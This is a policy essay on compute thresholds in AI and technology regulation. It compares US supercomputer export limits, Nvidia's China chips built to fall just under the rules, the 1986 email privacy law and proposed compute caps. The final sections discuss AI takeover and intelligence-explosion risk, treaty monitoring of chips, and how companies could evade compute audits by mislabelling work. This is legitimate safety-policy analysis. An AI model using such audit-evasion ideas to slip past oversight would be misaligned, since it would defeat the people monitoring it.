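| January 1996 | 7,000 | Fast computers had spread worldwide | 2,000, under a law of November 1997 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Advances in computer technology | 6,500, early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Advances in microprocessors | 12,500, August 2000 |
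| October 2000 | 28,000 | Machines this fast were widely on sale | 28,000, February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Rapid advances in computing | 85,000, March 2001 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips | 190,000, same date |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) | MTOPS no longer ranked computers properly | Same level and date |

### Congress's waiting period

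The last column exists because Congress tightened the rules. Russia had evaded the licensing requirements to obtain 16 IBM computers for Sarov, where the Soviet Union designed its hydrogen bomb, and an American supercomputer had turned up at a Chinese military research institute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* says that such reports led to the change.

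A law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a third-tier buyer any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If any of four government departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level, but had to justify the change to Congress and then wait 180 days.

In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review its limits every six months, so a new notification level would take effect at about the time the next review was due. This caused a problem in October 2000, when the licence limit rose at once to 28,000 MTOPS but the notification level had to stay at 12,500 until February 26, 2001. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) called the new licence limit "a realistic and enforceable control level", but the administration had raised it again, to 85,000, before the notification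 level changed. For more than five weeks, exporters had to give notice of every machine between 12,500 and 85,000 MTOPS, according to the *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-licensing agency.

Congress had already cut the wait for later changes to 60 days. The delay did limited harm, because exporters could still sell the machines if nobody objected.

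### Faster chips and linked machines

In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected a 6,100-MTOPS chip that autumn, and a server with four of them would reach about 24,000 MTOPS. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the rules in force in 1996, the faster of these desktops would have needed a licence for export to any buyer in China.

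Officials could raise the limit to keep up with faster chips, but that did not address clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to share one large calculation. The licence limit was 28,000 MTOPS, and engineers had already built clusters rated at about 70,000 from parts on general sale. On paper, that would take 20 processors of 3,500 MTOPS each, none of which needed an export licence. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. According to an analysis at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Newsom used the same phrase 24 years later about SB 1047's trigger.

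These figures come from *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In 1998, GAO reviewed the 1996 limits and found that nobody had assessed what particular countries could do with faster computers. It asked the Defense Department to make that assessment, but the department still had not done so by 2000.

In its 2000 review, GAO called the whole system ineffective and MTOPS "outdated and invalid". The measure depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Two computers with the same rating could differ twofold in real performance. GAO also faulted the president's case for the new limit. The law required him to address every potential military use of the computers he was releasing from control, but his report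 covered only 22. A government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on machines between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that the October revision released.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the increase in the limit to 85,000 was also inadequately justified. The next increase was based on a forecast from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit. The forecast was that ten named companies would soon sell servers with 32 Itanium chips. GAO checked with all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one.

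Clusters are a weaker reason to abandon export limits than the figure of 70,000 suggests. Adding up the ratings of linked machines ignores the time they spend passing work to one another, and some problems cannot be split among machines. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. GAO added that the 190,000 limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build. The State Department replied that clusters had made high-performance computers impossible to control.

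### A new measure after ten years

A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. Officials then changed the threshold six times before replacing the measure. Experts disagreed about what should replace it. One option, counting processors, required a definition of a processor that the industry did not have. The 1997 law also referred to composite theoretical performance by name. In January 2001, President Clinton said he would prefer to end the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the law required him to keep them.

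The replacement, adjusted peak performance, took effect in April 2006, after the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, had agreed to it. It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and weights them by the type of processor:

APP = sum over all processors of (W × R)

R is a processor's speed in trillions of operations a second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that vector machines did better on important military problems, and that the old formula could overstate the performance of cheap chips on scientific work by a factor of two. With the limit set at 0.75, a vector computer needed a licence if its speed exceeded 0.83 trillion operations a second, and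 a non-vector computer needed one above 2.5 trillion.

The new measure distinguished special machines from common ones more accurately, but its threshold was no better justified. GAO reported in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that it could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75. Of the 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now be exported to countries such as China without a licence. The Defense Department responded that computing changed too fast for anyone to analyse every military use.

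The limit has since risen several times under the same 1997 law. Wassenaar members agreed on one increase in December 2009, and the president reported it to Congress 14 months later, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### The A800 and H800

In October 2022 the United States applied a new pair of limits to AI chips bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only if a chip met both conditions:

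- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more;
- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.

Developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so fast links matter as well as fast arithmetic. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. Both figures were at or just above the limits, so officials probably chose the limits with this chip in mind.

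The rule restricted a chip only if it met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it slowed the links on the faster H100 in the same way to make the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. Both chips kept the full AI processing power of the originals.

The Bureau closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the limit on links and kept the product of speed and bit length, now called total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data-centre chips, the thresholds in Export Compliance Daily and the main limit of 4,800 amount to three tests, and a chip that meets any of them is controlled:

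- total processing performance of at least 4,800;
- at least 2,400, with a density of at least 1.6;
- at least 1,600, with a density of at least 3.2.

The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density measure was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a company split the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a performance of 1,664 and the same density, about 6, so it would be restricted under the third test. Four equal chips would have a performance of 1,248 each and would not be restricted, but the buyer would have to link more of them.

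### The H20

Nvidia's next Chinese model, the H20, fell just under the new limits. The table uses Nvidia's specifications and the reported figures for the H20.

| Chip | Processing performance | Links (gigabytes a second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
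| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The H20's processing performance was 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold, and its density was below 3.2, the limit that applied at that level. It had about 85 per cent less processing power than the H100, a far larger cut than Nvidia had made for the H800. But Nvidia restored the fast links, which the rule no longer limited, and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, which means running a finished model. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference, which reasoning models were making more important.

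In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government left the 2023 thresholds unchanged but also required a licence for chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed. The EU has a similar power to designate a single model below its threshold. Using a letter was quick, but Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter.

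The government reversed its decision on the H20 in July 2025, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from sales of the chip in China. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption against such licences with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is below both limits. It has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, which the government had restricted by special letter nine months earlier. The rules changed because of a new policy on trade with China, since chips had not improved nearly that much in nine months.

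### A limit on exporting models

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended export controls from chips to AI models. Its January 2025 rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required a licence to send most countries the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its parameters.

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the control level would have risen as open models improved. The old computer limits followed the same reasoning, since a licence made little sense for a machine that China could buy elsewhere. The rule's adjustment was also automatic, so officials would not have had to forecast the market as they had with the Itanium servers. But it could only raise the threshold. If better methods had produced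 dangerous closed models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the rule would not have lowered the threshold to include them.

In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Did revision keep the limits useful?

An agency can evidently keep a technical number up to date. Officials revised the computer limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, and replaced the chip test about a year after introducing it.

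The Bureau of Industry and Security moved quickly on chips because it could issue rules first and take comments afterwards. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defends this practice, arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on equipment and parts. The harm a delay does depends on whether limits are being loosened or tightened. Congress's 180-day wait applied to loosening, so it meant some lost time and paperwork for American companies, but the same wait before a tightening would have defeated the purpose of the new limits.

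Even without such a wait, the United States tightened each limit only after the goods had been sold. Chinese companies had about a year to buy A800s and H800s and more than a year to buy H20s, and a new rule does not recover chips already sold. V3 came out more than a year after the United States had restricted the H800. This criticism fits the computer limits less well, because officials usually based them on what manufacturers expected to sell within the next six months, and in 2002 they changed the limit too early.

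The more serious problem with the computer limits is that officials kept adjusting them to the market and seldom checked them against the danger. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a computer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2002 a Chinese buyer could get a machine almost 200 times as fast without a licence. The Defense Department argued, reasonably, that controlling only the most advanced machines would preserve America's lead. That works if the aim is to stay ahead, but not if it is to stop another country from reaching a fixed ability, such as designing a better warhead.

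### What carries over to AI models

Model thresholds can have the same two aims. Erben and colleagues wanted a higher EU threshold partly because so many models would exceed the current one, much as American officials raised the computer limit when fast machines became common. Wide availability is a good reason to lift an export control, since a refused buyer will buy elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason to exempt a model from safety tests, because it doesn't make a dangerous model any safer.

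A rule that rates one AI model at a time can miss a system built from several models and tools, just as a rule that rates one computer at a time misses what a cluster can do. AI developers can also design their products to fall just within a limit, as chip makers do. Chip makers usually have to give up some performance, as Nvidia did when it cut the H800's link speed and most of the H20's processing power. An AI developer with better training methods can stay below a compute threshold without giving anything up.

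Hardware limits are also easier to check than training-compute thresholds. The 2022 rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual, and anyone who buys the chip can test that claim. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's figure for a model's training compute. A chip's rated speed also stays much the same after the sale, while a released model can still improve.

Export officials can stop chips at a border, and very few companies make the best ones. If a limit turns out to be too loose, officials can at least block the next shipment. But anyone can copy a published model's parameters, so once a developer has released a dangerous model that falls below a training-compute threshold, lowering the threshold will affect only later models.

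## The 1986 email privacy law that Congress left in place

American export officials could change the computer limit themselves, sometimes after a waiting period, but only Congress can change the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA). The law sets out when investigators may obtain people's email from the companies that store it. It contains a 180-day limit that suited the way people used email in the 1980s and was still in the statute in 2026, long after those habits had disappeared.

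### The 180-day rule

In 1986 people dialled up a server, downloaded their new messages to a personal computer and usually left no copies on the server. Storage was expensive, so providers had little reason to keep old mail. Congress assumed that if a message was still on the server after 180 days, its owner had abandoned it, "like trash on a street corner", as Representative Kevin Yoder put it in The Intercept's *Email Privacy Bill Passes House Unanimously* (2016). Yoder sponsored a bill to repeal the rule.

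The law thus used a message's age as a proxy for whether its owner still wanted it. For mail up to 180 days old, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires investigators to get a warrant, which a judge will issue only on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For older mail, they can use a subpoena, which requires only that the material be relevant to an investigation and which an agency can often issue without a judge's approval. They can also use a court order based on reasonable suspicion, a standard between relevance and probable cause.

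Pell and Salgado (2026) add in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that some interpretations also remove the warrant requirement for a message once the user has opened it.

The rule did little harm while few people had old mail on a server. That changed as storage became cheap, especially after Google began offering a free gigabyte in 2004. If someone has kept ten years of email that arrived at a steady rate, the statute requires a warrant for only the latest 180 days, about 5 per cent, and lets investigators get the rest with a subpoena. If the same person had printed the messages and put them in a desk drawer at home, investigators would normally need a warrant to search for any of them.

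Changing the age limit would not have solved this. A five-year limit would protect half the mail in the example, but the owner would not have abandoned the other half either. An email's age no longer showed whether its owner had abandoned it, so fixing the law would have required Congress to drop age as the measure, as export officials eventually dropped MTOPS.

Legislators thought the law would need updating after one decade or perhaps two, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026).

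### Warshak

A court fixed most of the problem. Steven Warshak ran a company that sold herbal supplements, and the government suspected him of fraud. In 2005 it used a subpoena and then a court order, but never a warrant, to obtain 27,740 of his emails from his internet provider, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *U.S. v. Warshak* (2010).

Warshak appealed his conviction to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The judges compared an email to a letter or a phone call. The police need a warrant to open a sealed letter at the post office, and the judges saw no reason to let them get the same words from an internet company without one. The court therefore held that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, required a warrant for email of any age. It held the 1986 law unconstitutional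 to the extent that it let the government obtain email without a warrant. But it let the prosecutors keep Warshak's emails as evidence because the investigators had relied on the law in good faith.

The ruling binds courts in only four states, Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but Arnold & Porter's *Sixth Circuit Requires Warrants for Production* (2011) correctly predicted that its effects would reach further. Google, Microsoft and other large providers began to demand warrants for email nationwide. The Justice Department started using warrants for email in all criminal cases and made this its formal policy in 2013. Since then, federal prosecutors have not followed the procedure that the statute describes.

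### A unanimous vote and no new law

The Email Privacy Act would have written the new practice into the statute. By April 2016, 315 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored it, and the House Judiciary Committee approved it 28 to 0, according to Fortune's *Stalled Email Privacy Bill Advances in Congress* (2016). Two weeks later the full House passed it 419 to 0.

The next day Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said members of both parties had concerns about the bill's effect on law enforcement, The Washington Times (2016) reported. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, also objected. The SEC brings civil cases and cannot apply for a criminal warrant, so the bill would have stopped it from getting a suspect's email from the provider. Its enforcement director said the bill would create "a dangerous digital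 shelter for fraudsters", according to Techdirt's *SEC And Chuck Grassley Still Trying To Stop Email Privacy Act* (2016).

Senators then proposed amendments, including one that would have let the FBI obtain records of people's internet activity without a judge's approval. Next TV's *House Passes Email Privacy Act* says that the amendments could have undone the compromise behind the bill, and that the committee postponed the bill. The full Senate never voted on it. The House passed the bill again in 2017, and in 2018 supporters tried to attach the same warrant rule to a larger bill, but neither attempt changed the 1986 law.

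Suzan DelBene and Warren Davidson introduced the *Email Privacy Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2026. FastDemocracy's *S 4649* (2026) shows that a Senate version followed on June 1 and went to the Judiciary Committee, where the 2016 bill had stalled. Members have introduced bills to update ECPA in every Congress for 15 years.

### What stopped Congress

Scholars call the general version of this failure the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), a law professor, argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules at all.

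The difference in speed explains how the 180-day rule went out of date, but not why it has lasted. Email storage changed over many years, and Congress has had forty years to respond. At least three other obstacles helped keep the rule in place at different times.

Congress mostly ignored the rule for its first two decades. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts had helped it write the 1986 law. But inattention cannot explain why a bill failed after 419 representatives voted for it.

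By 2016 the main opponents were investigators who benefited from the old rule. The SEC knew exactly what it would lose, but most of the hundreds of millions of email users who would gain would never learn whether an agency had read their mail. The Warshak ruling had probably also made the bill less urgent, because it had already ended the practice that most worried those users.

This small group could stop the bill because it had to block it only once, while supporters had to win in committee and on the floor in both chambers before the two-year Congress ended. The Senate would quite likely have passed the House's text if it had held a vote.

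The obstacles to updating a compute threshold call for different remedies. A mandatory review, such as California's yearly report, makes officials pay attention. Letting an agency change the number avoids most of the legislative procedure. Neither does much about lobbying by companies that profit from an outdated threshold.

### Do agencies get stuck too?

Letting an agency set the number helps only if the agency can revise its own rules, and many American lawyers doubt that it can. US federal agencies normally make a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting public comments and then issuing a final version with reasons. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that courts, presidents and Congress had added so many requirements that the process had "ossified", or become rigid. Courts had begun to take what lawyers call a "hard look" at an agency's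 reasoning, so agencies spent years preparing answers to every serious objection. McGarity thought that as a result agencies regulated too little and too slowly, abandoned proposals, and turned to informal guidance to avoid the process.

The theory also applies to old rules. McGarity (2013) told the Senate in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* that an agency that has gone through the expense and turmoil of writing a rule "has every incentive to leave well enough alone". The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years, but the agency has rarely finished a review unless someone sued. A mandatory review may therefore need someone who can sue when officials ignore it.

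For twenty years the evidence for ossification came mostly from case studies of notoriously slow rules. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) instead examined all the rules that the Department of the Interior had made through public comment between 1950 and 1990. They found 2,718 final rules, on subjects from endangered species to mining, matched each one with its proposal, and compared the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years that followed.

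| Outcome of proposals | 1950 to 1975 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Became final rules at all | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |

Rulemaking clearly slowed down, but the department still issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period, and finished about 90 per cent of them within two years. Only 17 rules in the whole set took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had started answering public comments. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for widespread ossification was mixed and fairly weak.

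*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) reached a similar conclusion for all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites an earlier study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and delay.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study began measuring too late, because agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal. In a study of 90 EPA rulemakings, the stage before publication took an average of four years, and the stage after it took one and a half. Pierce applied this ratio to Interior rules that took two years after publication, which gives a total of 2 × 5.5 / 1.5, or about 7.3 years. The calculation is weak, because the 90 rulemakings concerned toxic air pollution and nobody has shown that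 a typical Interior rule needs similar preparation. But the general point is sound, and Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they did not measure the earlier stage.

Pierce also limited the theory to controversial rules with high stakes, roughly those that the White House classes as economically significant, about a hundred a year. McGarity likewise conceded in 2013 that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones. The Interior data fit this narrower version. After 1973 the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but just under 60 per cent of its rules on endangered species, which are often contentious and depend on complicated science. However, Pierce admits that nobody has systematically studied a large set of high-stakes rules.

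Changing the number in a compute threshold would take little drafting, but the stakes would be high, and the affected companies have billions of dollars and would contest the evidence for the new number. The frequent revisions of the computer export limit are only partly reassuring, because federal law exempts military and foreign affairs from the usual comment process. A federal agency in charge of a threshold for American developers would normally have no such exemption.

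A state agency might find it easier to update a rule. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found that their agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly, although these officials were describing their own work. In Europe, burdensome procedures are a poor explanation for the Commission's delay over its 10^25 threshold, since a delegated act is fairly quick.

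### Could a court repair a compute threshold?

Courts could fix the email rule because it gave the government a power, and the US Constitution limits government power. A compute threshold that is too high instead frees a private company from a duty. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from one another. Someone harmed by a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold, would therefore have no constitutional right to have the law applied to it.

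Developers have better constitutional arguments than victims do. A company above the threshold could claim that a duty to publish safety documents violates its freedom of speech, or that the threshold is arbitrary. The second claim would probably fail, because American courts let legislatures draw rough lines when they regulate business. If either claim succeeded, the court would remove duties, which might free some developers that the threshold wrongly covers but would not extend the law to any that it wrongly leaves out.

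European human rights law goes somewhat further. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. Someone could bring a similar case about AI. But the court left Switzerland to choose its own measures, and judges would be very unlikely to set a training-compute threshold themselves.

Even a court willing to strike out a compute threshold would have no rule to replace it with. The judges in Warshak could strike out the exception for old mail because the statute already required a warrant for new mail. If a judge struck out the 10^26 figure in California's SB 53, the law would no longer define a frontier model, and its duties would apply to nobody until the legislature acted.

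The other half of the fix for email privacy came from companies, and it would also be hard to repeat for compute thresholds. Email providers held the mail and could refuse to hand it over, as their customers wanted. A developer just below a compute threshold usually saves money by staying exempt. Some leading developers have asked for stricter rules anyway, as Anthropic did when it supported a 10^25 threshold, but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny won't.

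Courts are also slow. Brookings looks at four Supreme Court rulings on newer ways of searching, including thermal cameras, GPS trackers and phone location records, which came between almost five and more than nine years after the searches. In five years, roughly the shortest of those delays, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 32-fold, from 10^26 operations to about 3 × 10^24, even if algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year.

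Such rulings also tend to settle one question at a time. In 2018 the Court required a warrant for seven days or more of a phone's past locations, but expressly left open whether the police need one to track a phone live. In April 2026 it was due to hear a case about a 2019 warrant that made a company search its records for every phone near a certain place. By then the company had changed its service and could no longer answer such warrants as it had.

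## Proposed treaties and laws that cap computation

California and the EU use compute thresholds to decide which developers must test their models and report on them. Some proposed treaties and laws would use compute to decide what developers may build at all. An error in the measure would then do far more harm, because the cap would ban harmless models if it were too low and permit the disaster it was meant to prevent if it were too high.

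### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. They think building it with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries could join.

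| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved methods, and waits for American and Chinese inspectors on site to agree |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Post-training, or any further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

The main cap in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is a tenth of the EU's training-compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek could not have trained V3 under it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the cap below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025 because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because better methods will make later models trained with the same compute more capable. The treaty's technical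 body could still authorise larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The post-training cap is more likely to restrict some techniques than others. Judging by the chip time DeepSeek spent, R1's reinforcement learning took about 1.8 × 10^23 operations in total, so its legality might depend on whether inspectors counted it as one run or several. Distilling R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters took about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, which would need no approval.

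Inspectors would enforce the caps by monitoring chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared and monitored site. Running efficiently, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a smaller cluster could hardly break the main cap. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from the Dutch company ASML. At the monitored sites, inspectors could use cameras and power readings. They could also slow the links between chips, because training needs much faster links than inference.

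The draft allows faster changes to its thresholds than any law described so far. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A country that had found a way to make progress while staying below the old threshold would have a reason to refuse.

### Why the cap needs limits on research

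Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep giving the same protection, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so by the fourth year inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year instead, they would have to start in about two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

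Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed for language models 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that would leave the technical body little time to react.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train outside monitored sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Countries would have to monitor some of this research and ban the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

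This part is much harder to enforce than the cap because it requires judging whether an idea would "significantly increase model capabilities", not just counting chips. For example, a better way to clean medical data might also improve a general-purpose model. To detect violations, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few people working on a different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers, in which case neither chip inspections nor staff lists would reveal much.

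Restricting AI research by treaty would do serious harm to free inquiry. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. An AI treaty would raise the same question in a field whose researchers are used to publishing nearly everything.

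Imperfect enforcement could still help a great deal. If the restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, home computers would become a concern in nearly eleven years instead of four. Most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law, so a ban on funding and publication might slow progress that much without catching every violator. It would do much less against a government that wanted to cheat.

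### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, which describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, known as Plan A, all AI research would instead become public, and dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes how the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The two countries would then set a limit on AI models' capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when models are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

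The plan assumes that inspectors find 98.5 per cent of chips and that a rival government hides the other 1.5 per cent. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Astral Codex Ten concedes that an agreement between countries that do not trust each other would become impossible if researchers could train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns.

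Publishing research gives a secret project good methods. Defenders of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* reply that a secret project still lacks chips, while lawful companies keep adding them and stay ahead. Tom Davidson objects that adding chips creates a huge stock of computing power, which companies could use for capabilities research if the agreement collapsed. In a list of open questions written the day after the plan was published, Thomas Larsen accepts that a version that capped compute might be easier to enforce.

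### Capping a share of compute

On November 18, 2026, two of the plan's authors made a smaller proposal that companies could adopt without a treaty. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type and the hours used.
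2. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and convert the hours on different chips into one unit.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities work takes 66 per cent of a company's compute, including 2 per cent that serves customers but also produces training data. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by one year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to prepare something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

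Efficiency gains weaken an absolute cap. If efficiency triples, a developer limited to 10^24 operations can build what used to take 3 × 10^24. Limiting capabilities work to 15 per cent of a company's compute would still remove more than three-quarters of the compute that the company in the example would otherwise use for it. The limit would also slow the research that produces the efficiency gains. Larsen's best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, going from 66 to 15 per cent would make it about three times slower.

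However, a cap set as a share of a company's compute does not rule out any level of capability, and the amount of compute it allows grows with the company. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's spending on computing, 15 per cent of the new total will equal 66 per cent of the original total after about 13 months. The company would still be slower than without the cap. Such a cap also favours larger companies, since 15 per cent of five million chips is more than 66 per cent of one million.

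The bigger weakness is that computation is hard to classify, because a chip performs the same kinds of operations whether it is training a stronger model or testing a safety method. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole but discourages some useful safety research. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to write, that there are many edge cases, and that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

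In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about companies using unlogged outside compute and labelling capabilities work as something else, both of which can happen without anyone deciding to lie. They think stricter audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 15 per cent, the capped amount, might be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent over the cap.

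### California's SB 27

Less than three weeks later, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a similar proposal, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It appeared on the same day as AB 1, the bill to repair SB 53. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, SB 27 would cap the compute that large developers use to build more capable systems. It would also require them to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers.

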